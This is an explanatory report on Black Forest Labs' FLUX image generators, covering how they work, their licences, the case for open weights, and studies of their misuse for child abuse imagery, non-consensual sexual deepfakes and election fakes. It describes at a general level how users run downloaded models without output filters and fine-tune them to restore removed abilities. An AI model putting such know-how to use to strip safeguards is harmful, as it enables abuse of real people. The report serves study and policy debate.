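# Black Forest Labs and the debate over open-weight image generators

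## Black Forest Labs, FLUX and what releasing weights means

Black Forest Labs (BFL) is a German-American company that develops FLUX, a family of artificial intelligence models for making and editing images. A user types a description, or prompt, and the model generates a matching image. Recent versions can also alter photographs that the user supplies. Like most of its competitors, BFL sells access to its strongest models through an online service, but it also publishes some models as files that anyone can download, run on their own computer and change.

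Releasing weights is controversial because the files that let a student or a small firm work without asking permission also let other people make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. FLUX is a useful case for judging whether companies should release capable image generators this way, because Black Forest Labs has published models under several sets of terms and has documented at least some of its efforts to prevent misuse.

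### The company

Three of BFL's founders, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, were among the researchers who developed latent diffusion, a method that sharply reduced the computation needed to generate images. They described it in a paper first circulated in December 2021. The method became the basis of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that brought image generation to ordinary home computers. The London company Stability AI helped release its weights in August 2022. The three later worked at Stability AI and left in early 2024.

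BFL launched publicly that August with its first model family, FLUX.1, and $31 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By October 2026 it had raised more than $450 million and had a team of 100 in Freiburg and San Francisco, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The largest round, $300 million in December 2025, valued the company at $3.25 billion. Many people use FLUX without knowing it because Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft have built on the models, which became widely known early on through their use in X's chatbot, Grok. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) puts total downloads of three widely used open models by the company's founding team at over 400 million.

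### How a text-to-image model works

Training starts from a very large collection of captioned images. A first network compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent, from which it can rebuild the picture with little visible loss. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers, counting three colours) became a latent of 16,384 numbers. The most computationally demanding part of the work uses these latents instead of the full pictures, which reduces the computation needed.

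The main network then learns to turn noise into pictures. The training program takes a latent x₀, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption c, and predicts the direction from the picture to the noise, which is ε − x₀. The program measures the squared error of the prediction v, ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖², and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across the whole collection. BFL says FLUX.2 uses this version of the method, called rectified flow. The first Stable Diffusion models predicted the noise itself and mixed it in on a different schedule, but the idea is much the same.

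To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the direction, takes a small step back along it, and repeats. The prompt guides every step, because the network has learned which directions go with which captions. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives timings for the company's latest downloadable model, using 50 steps for the base version and 16 for a "distilled" version, which was trained further to produce a comparable picture in fewer steps.

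A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. The image generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each or 5.6 gigabytes at one byte each, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Training the model took data-centre hardware, but a gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory can run it. Black Forest Labs reported that one mid-range card generates an image in under nine seconds.

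### What changes when the weights are public

A hosted model is available only through a service. The weights stay on the operator's servers, and the operator can filter or refuse requests, keep logs, close accounts, or replace the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run outside the developer's control, whatever its licence.

The most immediate difference is that the user can work offline. No operator sees the prompt or the picture, so none can refuse or report it. The user can also leave out the output filter, a separate program that checks prompts or finished images and blocks those that break the rules. BFL supplies filters with its open-weight models, but the models work without them.

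Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new examples. A retailer might use it to teach a model its product range, or an illustrator to teach a model a drawing style. It can add an ability the model lacked or restore one the developer tried to remove.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which demands a lot of memory: the computer has to hold the weights and also the working figures for updating each of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021 for language models, avoids most of that. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains only a correction, built by multiplying two thin matrices together:

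W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. This tends to be enough because teaching a finished model one style or one object takes only a narrow adjustment to what it has already learned. The result is a small file that people can share separately and load on top of the base model. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, common training tools supported LoRA from the day of release.

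Finally, the user can pass the model on, altered or not, which makes a release permanent. Black Forest Labs acknowledged that it cannot fully withdraw all copies of a model if someone finds a vulnerability after release. If the model were hosted, the same flaw could be fixed in one place.

The dispute over these freedoms is mainly about a few kinds of image. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers both photographs and AI-generated images of abuse. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means sexual images of a real person made with AI without that person's consent, though the term is usually broader. A deepfake is a synthetic image or video of an identifiable real person, sexual or not, so a fabricated picture of a politician taking a bribe is a deepfake but not NCII.

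Developers can apply some defences before release. Data filtering removes chosen kinds of images, such as pornography, from the data before training begins. The usual tool for finding illegal images already known to the authorities is hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of files so that nobody has to view them. It cannot find an image that is not yet on a list. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it produce forbidden output. BFL reports using data filtering, outside red-teaming, and further training meant to suppress sexual content.

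### The releases and their licences

BFL's policy on openness has always varied by model. Each generation of FLUX has come in several versions, and the company has tended to release the smaller ones on less restrictive terms.

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | Public weights, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B (4 billion parameters) | January 2026 | Public weights, Apache 2.0 |
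| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | Public weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (32 billion) | November 2025 | Public weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B (9 billion) | January 2026 | Public weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein (5.6 billion) | October 2026 | Public weights, FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | Hosted service; commercial licensing of FLUX weights |

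In these figures, "parameter" means "weight". The dates for FLUX.2 come from the code repository, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025).

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model, provided they keep the notices that go with it. Black Forest Labs' help page *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* describes [klein] 4B as "fully open, no restrictions". The 4B models are also among the easiest to run. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* lists 8.4 gigabytes of graphics memory for the distilled 4B version, which an ordinary gaming card can provide, and 19.6 for the distilled 9B, which requires an expensive one.

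The non-commercial licence allows personal use, research, charitable work and testing free of charge. The version for [klein] 9B prohibits any use that earns revenue or affects end users, as well as using the model to train others for commercial purposes. The earlier licence for FLUX.1 [dev], reproduced in the catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, sets these limits in nearly the same words. A business that wants to run one of these models has to pay. In September 2025, Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* set the fee at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image after that, so a firm making 300,000 images a month would owe $2,999. The contract, *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, covers only building the model into the customer's own application.

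FLUX 3 Image Klein is released under a newer licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. BFL named the licence in its announcement but didn't give the terms there, so a business would have to read the licence itself before assuming that it gives the same freedoms as Apache 2.0.

At the closed end, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced that the full FLUX 3 model, which learned from video and audio as well as images, went to early-access users in July 2026. FLUX 3.1 Image followed on 3 December as a hosted model. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the company also offered to license FLUX weights to firms that want to fine-tune a model and run it on their own machines. These weights leave the company's servers, but they go to known customers under contract rather than being available for the public to download.

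These distinctions matter a great deal to a company with lawyers. They matter much less for misuse. BFL says that the licences on its most capable open-weight models forbid unlawful use and require the user to run filters, and a business that ignored those clauses would risk a lawsuit. Somebody making illegal images at home is already breaking the criminal law and is unlikely to worry about a breach of licence. Apache 2.0, for its part, contains no rule about filters at all. It applies to [klein] 4B, one of the models that people can run most easily on modest hardware. (BFL's answer is that its [klein] models also proved the hardest of its releases to misuse in pre-release tests.)

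### What "open" leaves out

Anyone can rebuild a conventional open-source program from its published source code. Weights are closer to the finished program. To rebuild FLUX, an outsider would need the training data and training code, and BFL publishes neither. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, which covers FLUX.2 [dev], records no list of data sources, no training code and no scientific paper. It also notes that the model's licence lacks approval from the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the usual list of open-source licences. Even the weights are "gated", so users must complete an access step on the hosting site Hugging Face before downloading them.

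Californian and EU law now require BFL to disclose some information about its training data. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, its statement under Californian law, is a few paragraphs long and describes a "proprietary mix" of acquired, user-supplied, synthetic and in-house data. The EU's AI Act requires more. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its entry on the EU form, covers FLUX 3 and lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. Some of the data came from customers' use of FLUX through BFL's service, unless they opted out, and some consisted of images that earlier FLUX models had generated.

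BFL discloses little in the form about where the rest of the data came from. It names one public dataset as an example, a collection of first-person video, and says its private data came through "confidential commercial agreements" with suppliers it does not identify. It also states that neither BFL nor anyone acting for it used crawlers, which are programs that automatically collect material from websites. The question excludes public datasets that third parties have already compiled, so BFL's answer does not cover them. BFL also says it consults a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which websites' data to exclude, which suggests that at least some of the material originally came from the open web.

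AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, graded the document in *FLUX.3* (2026). It gave a B for transparency and a C for usefulness, and listed the description of private datasets among the parts that needed more detail. Both grades are better than is typical for the industry. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported typical grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the lab believed that another 20 models had no summary.

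A person who downloads FLUX can examine every weight and still not find out which images BFL trained it on. This limits what researchers can do with the model and also bears on safety. BFL says it removed known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic images before training, but outsiders cannot check that against the data and can only test what the finished model produces.

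## The case for openness: research, competition and European sovereignty

In June 2026 Robin Rombach, BFL's chief executive, spoke to G7 leaders at their summit in France. His audience included Presidents Macron and Trump, Chancellor Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the speech, published as Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach argued that visual AI models will soon be critical economic infrastructure, and that publishing them lets businesses build their own systems instead of renting from a handful of companies. He called open technology vital for transparency, competition and "strategic independence".

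He also conceded to the leaders that people can modify open models to produce unlawful and deeply harmful images, and that a developer may struggle to withdraw a model after release. He asked governments for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation, and warned them against "a focus on suppression over diffusion". In its February statement on misuse, Black Forest Labs had already called open research the "bedrock for competition, innovation, and security in AI". The claims about research, competition and sovereignty vary in strength, so they are best considered separately.

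### Research

Some research requires access to a model's weights, because the researcher has to read its internal values or retrain it. Nobody can know in advance everyone who would do this work well. If both claims are true, publishing weights should produce more and better research than keeping them on a company's servers.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 2023 Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford University built ControlNet, which lets a user guide Stable Diffusion with a sketch or the outline of a pose. They froze the original network, copied part of it, and trained the copy to process the extra image and feed adjustments back into the original. In 2025 Alec Helbling and colleagues read values from the layers in which FLUX.1 relates words to parts of a picture, and used them to map where each concept appeared. Neither team could have done this through a service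 that only accepts a prompt and returns an image.

Open weights also make large audits affordable. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce its training images. They generated 500 images for each of 350,000 captions, 175 million in all, and found about a hundred near-copies. Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 per image for FLUX 3 Image Klein on its hosted service, so the same test would cost nearly $1.6 million at that rate.

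But that audit also needed the training data, which was public for Stable Diffusion and is not for FLUX. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes weights as essential for several kinds of research on safety, security and the inner workings of models, but says that tracing how a bias passes from data to model requires the data too. The paper also argues that closed models hinder research in practice, because companies retire them, which stops others from repeating experiments, and because built-in safety measures can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of toxic speech.

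One objection is that researchers could have controlled access instead of open weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes this for advanced models that exceed agreed safety thresholds. Credentialed researchers could download them through verified-access programmes, much as medical researchers obtain data from UK Biobank, or experiment in a closed environment without downloading the weights. BFL has already done something similar by letting Cinder, the firm it hired to attack its models before release, see early and intermediate versions that the public never received.

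The difficulty is that the owner of a closed model decides who can test it. BFL also had Cinder run the same tests on rivals' open-weight models, which didn't require the rivals' permission. Carlini's team tested Imagen, a Google model that was closed at the time, but most of its members worked at Google or DeepMind. An outside critic might not have been given access. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) rejects the idea that "Secret is safer" on similar grounds, arguing that closed systems hide mistakes and leave the public to trust a brand.

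Research is a strong reason to have some capable open-weight models, but a weaker reason to release the weights of every new one. Researchers who study how image generators work can often use last year's models. Those looking for flaws in the newest model need access to it, but controlled access could be enough if the developer couldn't veto applicants or what they published.

### Competition

Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing alone for training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A company that rents a model instead has to accept the supplier's prices, content rules and retirement dates. If it has the weights, it can choose its own hardware and fine-tune the model on confidential data without sending that data to anyone. Publishing weights should therefore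 allow more companies to compete in selling products built on these models.

BFL's main evidence is popularity. In February the company ranked three models among the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face. Its figure of over 400 million downloads comes from those three. In June Rombach claimed credit for three of the top five open generative models of all time. His count includes Stable Diffusion, so it reflects the team's record more than BFL's market position. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many users a model has, since one company's servers may download the same file many times.

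Critics can fairly say that BFL holds back its best work. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana* reported that BFL kept the Pro and Flex versions of FLUX.2 on hosted services at launch. Still, the gap closes fairly quickly. About eleven months after FLUX.2 launched, the downloadable FLUX 3 Image Klein rated above FLUX.2 [pro] in BFL's internal evaluations. Last year's best model may be enough for a furniture shop or a small design application, but it won't help a start-up that wants to compete with BFL.

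Licences are a more serious problem for the argument. A company that ran a model itself under BFL's 2025 licence paid at least about a cent per image, not counting hardware. That is slightly more than the hosted price of FLUX 3 Image Klein a year later, though the models and dates differ. Such a customer is still, in effect, renting the model. The G7's digital ministers (2026) have proposed the name "Open Weights AI" for models under an open-source licence and "Weights Available AI" for models whose licence restricts use. By those definitions, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B is Open Weights AI and FLUX.2 [dev] is Weights Available AI.

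Free weights also bring in paying customers. BFL's announcement of FLUX 3 Image Klein points readers to its paid service and offers custom work to teams that need more speed. BFL's releases therefore depend partly on their commercial value to BFL. The weights a company already has are no less useful for that, but a company that builds its whole business on the next free version is taking a risk.

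Open models may also increase competition only among applications. Kapoor and colleagues thought they were unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and specialised chips. BFL, for example, trained FLUX 3 Image Klein on Nvidia hardware and worked with Nvidia on the versions that run on home computers.

### Sovereignty

Days before Rombach's speech, Europeans saw how depending on hosted models can leave them without access. The Trump administration, citing national security, barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said France could not "rely on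 the goodwill of certain partners", according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The European Commission held that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners, Euronews (2026) reported.

The sovereignty argument is that Europe needs capable AI models it can run and adapt itself, because its businesses and public bodies will increasingly depend on them. A foreign company or government can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that a user has downloaded.

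BFL had backed this position before the cut-off by signing Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to Macron, Merz and von der Leyen that the French AI company Mistral also signed. The signatories asked governments to use public purchasing to support open-source AI, fund its development and reserve publicly funded computing for it. BFL could benefit from all of these measures, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it.

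In February Black Forest Labs also described itself as "the only European and American lab releasing frontier open-weight models for visual generation", competing with Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. If this means that no other lab in Europe or America releases such models, the claim was out of date by October, when BFL's own comparison of open models included Krea 2, from the San Francisco company Krea.

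BFL's American ties complicate the sovereignty argument. It has an office in San Francisco, and its largest funding round was co-led by two American backers, Salesforce Ventures and AMP, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported. This is a common pattern. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts the EU's share of global venture capital fundraising at 5%, against 52% for the United States, and warns that growing technology companies increasingly move abroad or turn to foreign investors. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The Apply AI Strategy* proposes that public money go only to AI that is European-owned, European-governed and deployed on European infrastructure. BFL would have trouble meeting the ownership condition.

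If sovereignty means ownership, downloadable weights do little to secure it. A German hospital that runs FLUX gains no say over BFL, its investors or its next model.

With open weights, a hospital can keep the model, its prompts and its pictures on a server in its own building. The European Commission's proposed framework for cloud services takes account of where the infrastructure sits and how a service processes data sent to an AI model. Running the weights locally gives an institution direct control over both.

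Weights offer the most protection against being cut off, though only for the version already downloaded. An American order could conceivably stop BFL from publishing a successor, but it could not erase FLUX from computers in Europe. The user would still need replacement chips. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, considered a German government partnership with Nvidia sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. (Björn Ommer co-wrote the latent diffusion paper with three of BFL's founders.)

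In this narrow sense of sovereignty, BFL's being partly European matters little, because a Chinese model is just as hard to take away once downloaded. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre were testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. That is right if Europe also wants influence over future models, and for that purpose a lab with a large base in Freiburg has some value that downloaded files alone lack.

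The Commission largely supports openness in its strategy. It plans to back open-source AI models with "appropriate safeguards", although its examples of promising European open-source companies include Mistral but not BFL. Open models are among the cheaper parts of technological independence. The Commission expects its open-source measures to need about €2 billion of public and private money over seven years, compared with an additional €120 billion for semiconductors.

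Open image generators also cover only part of the need, because they can't replace advanced language models. At the G7, von der Leyen responded to the cut-off by arguing that Europeans should be able to use the best AI models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

### How much harm does a release add?

The Centre for Future Generations accepts many of these benefits but objects to leaving each release to the developer's judgement. It argues that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, and that users can strip out safeguards cheaply. The industry also has no common standard for deciding what is safe to publish, so one company may hold back a model as too dangerous while another releases a comparable one. The think tank wants openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", with stronger evidence required for riskier models. It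 says this would also protect openness, since one serious incident could provoke much harsher restrictions.

The proposal mainly targets advanced general-purpose models and would need care when applied to image generators. A rule based only on capability could allow a small model that runs on a home computer, even though making abusive images doesn't require the most capable model. The think tank would also consider the field of use and the setting in which people deploy a model, which makes more sense for FLUX.

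Any such rule needs a way to measure risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the harm that open release adds beyond what existing technology and closed models already allow. They illustrate their six-step framework using the example of sexual images altered or generated without the subject's consent.

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the likely offenders are individuals and online groups targeting public figures or people they know.
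2. **Establish the existing risk.** People were already making such images with photo-editing and face-swapping software.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include the removal of known images by online platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The comparison can be with the world as it stands or with a hosted release, whose own filters may fail.
5. **Ask how easily society could respond.** New laws, better detection or action by websites might reduce the added harm.
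6. **State the assumptions.** A conclusion may depend on how quickly models improve or how offenders adapt.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of them incomplete. The danger described in those six may have been real, but the studies did not show how much of it came from openness. Kapoor and colleagues also analysed non-consensual sexual images themselves and found "considerable marginal risk", partly because fine-tuned models make it much easier for people without expertise to target a specific person.

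Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot settle whether to publish a model, because it has no method for weighing risks against benefits. Benefits, like risks, need to be compared with what already exists. If a new FLUX model adds little harm because similar models are already available, it may add little to research or competition for the same reason. The clearest gains come when a release gives people something they lacked, such as a freer licence or a good model that runs on cheaper hardware. However, more people can also misuse a model that runs on cheaper hardware.

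## What the evidence shows about abuse images and deepfakes

The best evidence on how people misuse FLUX comes from two studies of sexual deepfakes that counted its use directly. Most of the evidence on CSAM concerns older models or doesn't identify the model, and the counts of election deepfakes from 2024 provide very little information about FLUX.

### Child sexual abuse material

People were using open image generators to make CSAM more than a year before FLUX existed. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) reported that offenders had adopted the same models and techniques that hobbyists used to make realistic adult pornography. The researchers expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

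Later that year David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, investigated whether such models had also been trained on real abuse images. He examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web. Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of it.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied mainly on two kinds of hash matching. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a known file, while a perceptual hash also finds resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel then looked for entries that closely resembled others in the dataset, and used classifiers (programs trained to recognise types of image) to find more candidates. Nobody on the team viewed abuse images. The team reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian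 Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The validated entries make up about one link in 5.8 million. Thiel thought even such a small share probably had some influence on a model, and worried that repeated copies of one picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. He noted that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about sexual activity and about children. It could therefore produce CSAM even if its training data contained only legal pornography and innocent photographs of children.

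LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023. It had filtered the links before first publishing them, but missed some illegal ones. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with lists of hashes from Thiel, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. It deleted 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's study had validated. As a precaution, it also removed some 65 million links that had both suspicious captions and high scores from an automated filter.

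LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. The figure is a reasonable upper bound for images that child-protection organisations already knew about, but not for all the CSAM in the dataset.

These findings implicate early versions of Stable Diffusion, but they do not show what BFL used to train FLUX. BFL has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat Thiel's test on it, and the lack of a similar finding about FLUX is weak evidence either way. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report problems. The abuse images in LAION-5B came to light because that dataset was public.

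In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn found that adapted versions of an early Stable Diffusion model were the most popular means of making CSAM in dark-web offender communities. FLUX had been available for only three months at the time, so the finding may no longer hold.

The most recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it recorded in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The rise is steep, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, which is 14% more than in 2024, according to the charity's announcement, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as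 public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 over the same period, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third.

The totals cover only what the charity's analysts found and assessed, and much of what offenders make stays on private devices or in encrypted chats. The totals can also jump when analysts find one large collection, since some creators produce big sets of images of the same child. AI images remain a small part of the problem by number. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counted 4,586 of them among 449,298 abuse images in 2025, or about 1%.

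None of these figures shows what share of the material came from FLUX or any other model. *Harm without limits* mentions Stable Diffusion as a popular image generator but does not say how much of the material came from it. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the charity quotes an offender praising a model as "uncensored" but removes the model's name. That is sensible, but it means the public cannot use the figures to compare developers.

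The IWF is much clearer about open-source systems in general, which it calls the "tool of choice" for offenders making CSAM because they work offline and without moderation. Its analysts saw offenders warn each other against hosted services, including Grok's image generator, for fear of being traced, and some forums ban users who try them. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 adapted models, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims. This is good evidence that downloadable weights matter to committed offenders, but the IWF's data can't show how much FLUX adds to the models they already had.

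### Sexual deepfakes

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models that people had adapted to depict real individuals. The study used the names, tags and descriptions of models on two large model-sharing sites and generated no images. On one site, 34,439 models were tagged "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs, and 97 of the 100 most popular depicted women. Some of the tagged models depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

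Many of these models may have had no sexual purpose. About 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". But the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid sexual tags, so the tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a downloaded model might never be used or might produce thousands of pictures.

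To compare FLUX with Stable Diffusion, the researchers searched both sites for models with either name (or "SD") in the title. They excluded those with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Variants labelled | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Depict a real person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7.3%) |
| Same, first site only | 35% | 11% |
| Same, second site only | 14.5% | 0.3% |
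| Title indicates sexual content | 208 (4.8%) | 411 (3.7%) |

The large gap in models of real people appears on both sites. FLUX models of this kind also spread quickly. By the end of 2024, when FLUX was five months old, they had about 722,000 downloads on the first site, compared with 759,000 for their Stable Diffusion counterparts. The two families differed little, however, in models with openly sexual titles.

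The percentages depend on how uploaders name their work. On the first site, the search found 1,884 models of real people, a small fraction of the 34,439 with the "Celebrity" tag. The minimum number of downloads explains some of the difference, but many uploaders probably also leave the base model out of the name. If Stable Diffusion users do this more often, the study understates Stable Diffusion's share. Making models of real people was also already an established hobby when FLUX arrived, whereas the Stable Diffusion total includes models from earlier years.

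Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that the release of FLUX.1 made deepfake models far more accessible, because uploads tagged "Celebrity" rose sharply in August 2024, the month BFL released it. This is plausible, but the monthly totals do not separate FLUX from other models. The site may have gained users that month or made it easier to train and upload models. Splitting the totals by base model would be a better test. If FLUX was responsible, most of the additional uploads should be FLUX models. A simultaneous fall in Stable Diffusion uploads would suggest that some people had switched from Stable Diffusion to FLUX.

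The study's other numbers allow only a rough check. The researchers identified 1,085 FLUX models of real people on the first site from August to December, less than half of the almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models that users uploaded in December alone. But their search missed so many models that FLUX could still explain much of the rise. The share of new FLUX LoRAs depicting real people also grew steadily and reached 44% in December. So FLUX quickly became a popular base for deepfakes, but the study doesn't show how many FLUX users would otherwise have made them with Stable Diffusion, and marginal risk depends on that number.

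In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied finished images, collecting posts for 41 days in early 2026 from a section of an anonymous forum where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. They identified 24,105 AI-generated items, including 8,203 videos. About 56% of the items and three-quarters of the requests were of people who were not celebrities. The 56% figure is approximate because the software that separated celebrities from others was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 images, but counting AI models of celebrities, as Hawkins and colleagues did, clearly misses many victims. Cui and colleagues attribute the shift from celebrities to other people partly to newer methods that need only one photograph of the victim.

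They attributed 15.3% of the fully synthetic images to FLUX, which comes to roughly 2,070 pictures, and 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family. There are several reasons to treat these shares with caution:

- **The attribution is a guess by software.** A commercial detector ranked the models that might have made each image, and the researchers accepted its first choice. Heavy fine-tuning could make that choice less reliable.
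- **It leaves out edited photographs.** The researchers found 2,363 pictures in which someone had altered a real photograph to remove clothing. They did not assign these to models because detectors often mistake them for unedited photographs.
- **A few people made much of the material.** Just 61 named users posted about a fifth of all items, and one of them posted 780. Their preferences could shift the shares considerably.
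- **It covers one public forum for six weeks.** Private groups and commercial "nudify" services may rely on different models.

We also can't tell from the label "Flux" which version someone used, or whether they ran it at home or through a service. But a count that didn't depend on the image detector gives some support for ranking FLUX as widely used but behind Stable Diffusion. Cui and colleagues gathered 4,216 adapted models that forum users had shared, sexual and otherwise, and found that 29.5% were built on FLUX and 35.9% on the most common base, a member of the Stable Diffusion family.

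Together, the two studies leave little doubt that people use FLUX to make NCII. They don't establish how the total amount of NCII would have changed if BFL had kept its weights private, since Stable Diffusion was already available and remained the more common choice on the forum. They also provide little evidence about BFL's newer safeguards, because Hawkins and colleagues' data end in December 2024, when FLUX.1 was the only generation, and Cui and colleagues don't separate the generations.

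### Elections and the two Grok episodes

FLUX became part of the debate over election deepfakes within two weeks of its release. In August 2024 X added image generation to its chatbot Grok, using FLUX.1. Users soon posted realistic pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other politicians in scenes that never happened. Several competing services refused such requests. OpenAI later said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the US election.

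The episode showed that FLUX could make convincing pictures of politicians, but it is poor evidence about open weights because Grok was a hosted service. X could have blocked the candidates' names or checked the finished images, and its users could have made the same pictures even if BFL had never published a model.

Researchers who counted election deepfakes in 2024 found fewer than many had feared. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. FLUX can't have contributed to any of them, because all three elections were over by early July and BFL released its first model in August.

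Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI, by editing old footage or captioning it falsely. By that reasoning, the marginal risk from any image generator, open or closed, was small in 2024.

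Both counts rely on cases that journalists or researchers noticed, so they may miss deepfakes that circulated in private groups or in small local races. They measure how often deepfakes appeared, not how many votes they changed. They are also too old to cover the US midterms of November 2026, by which time image and video models had improved a great deal.

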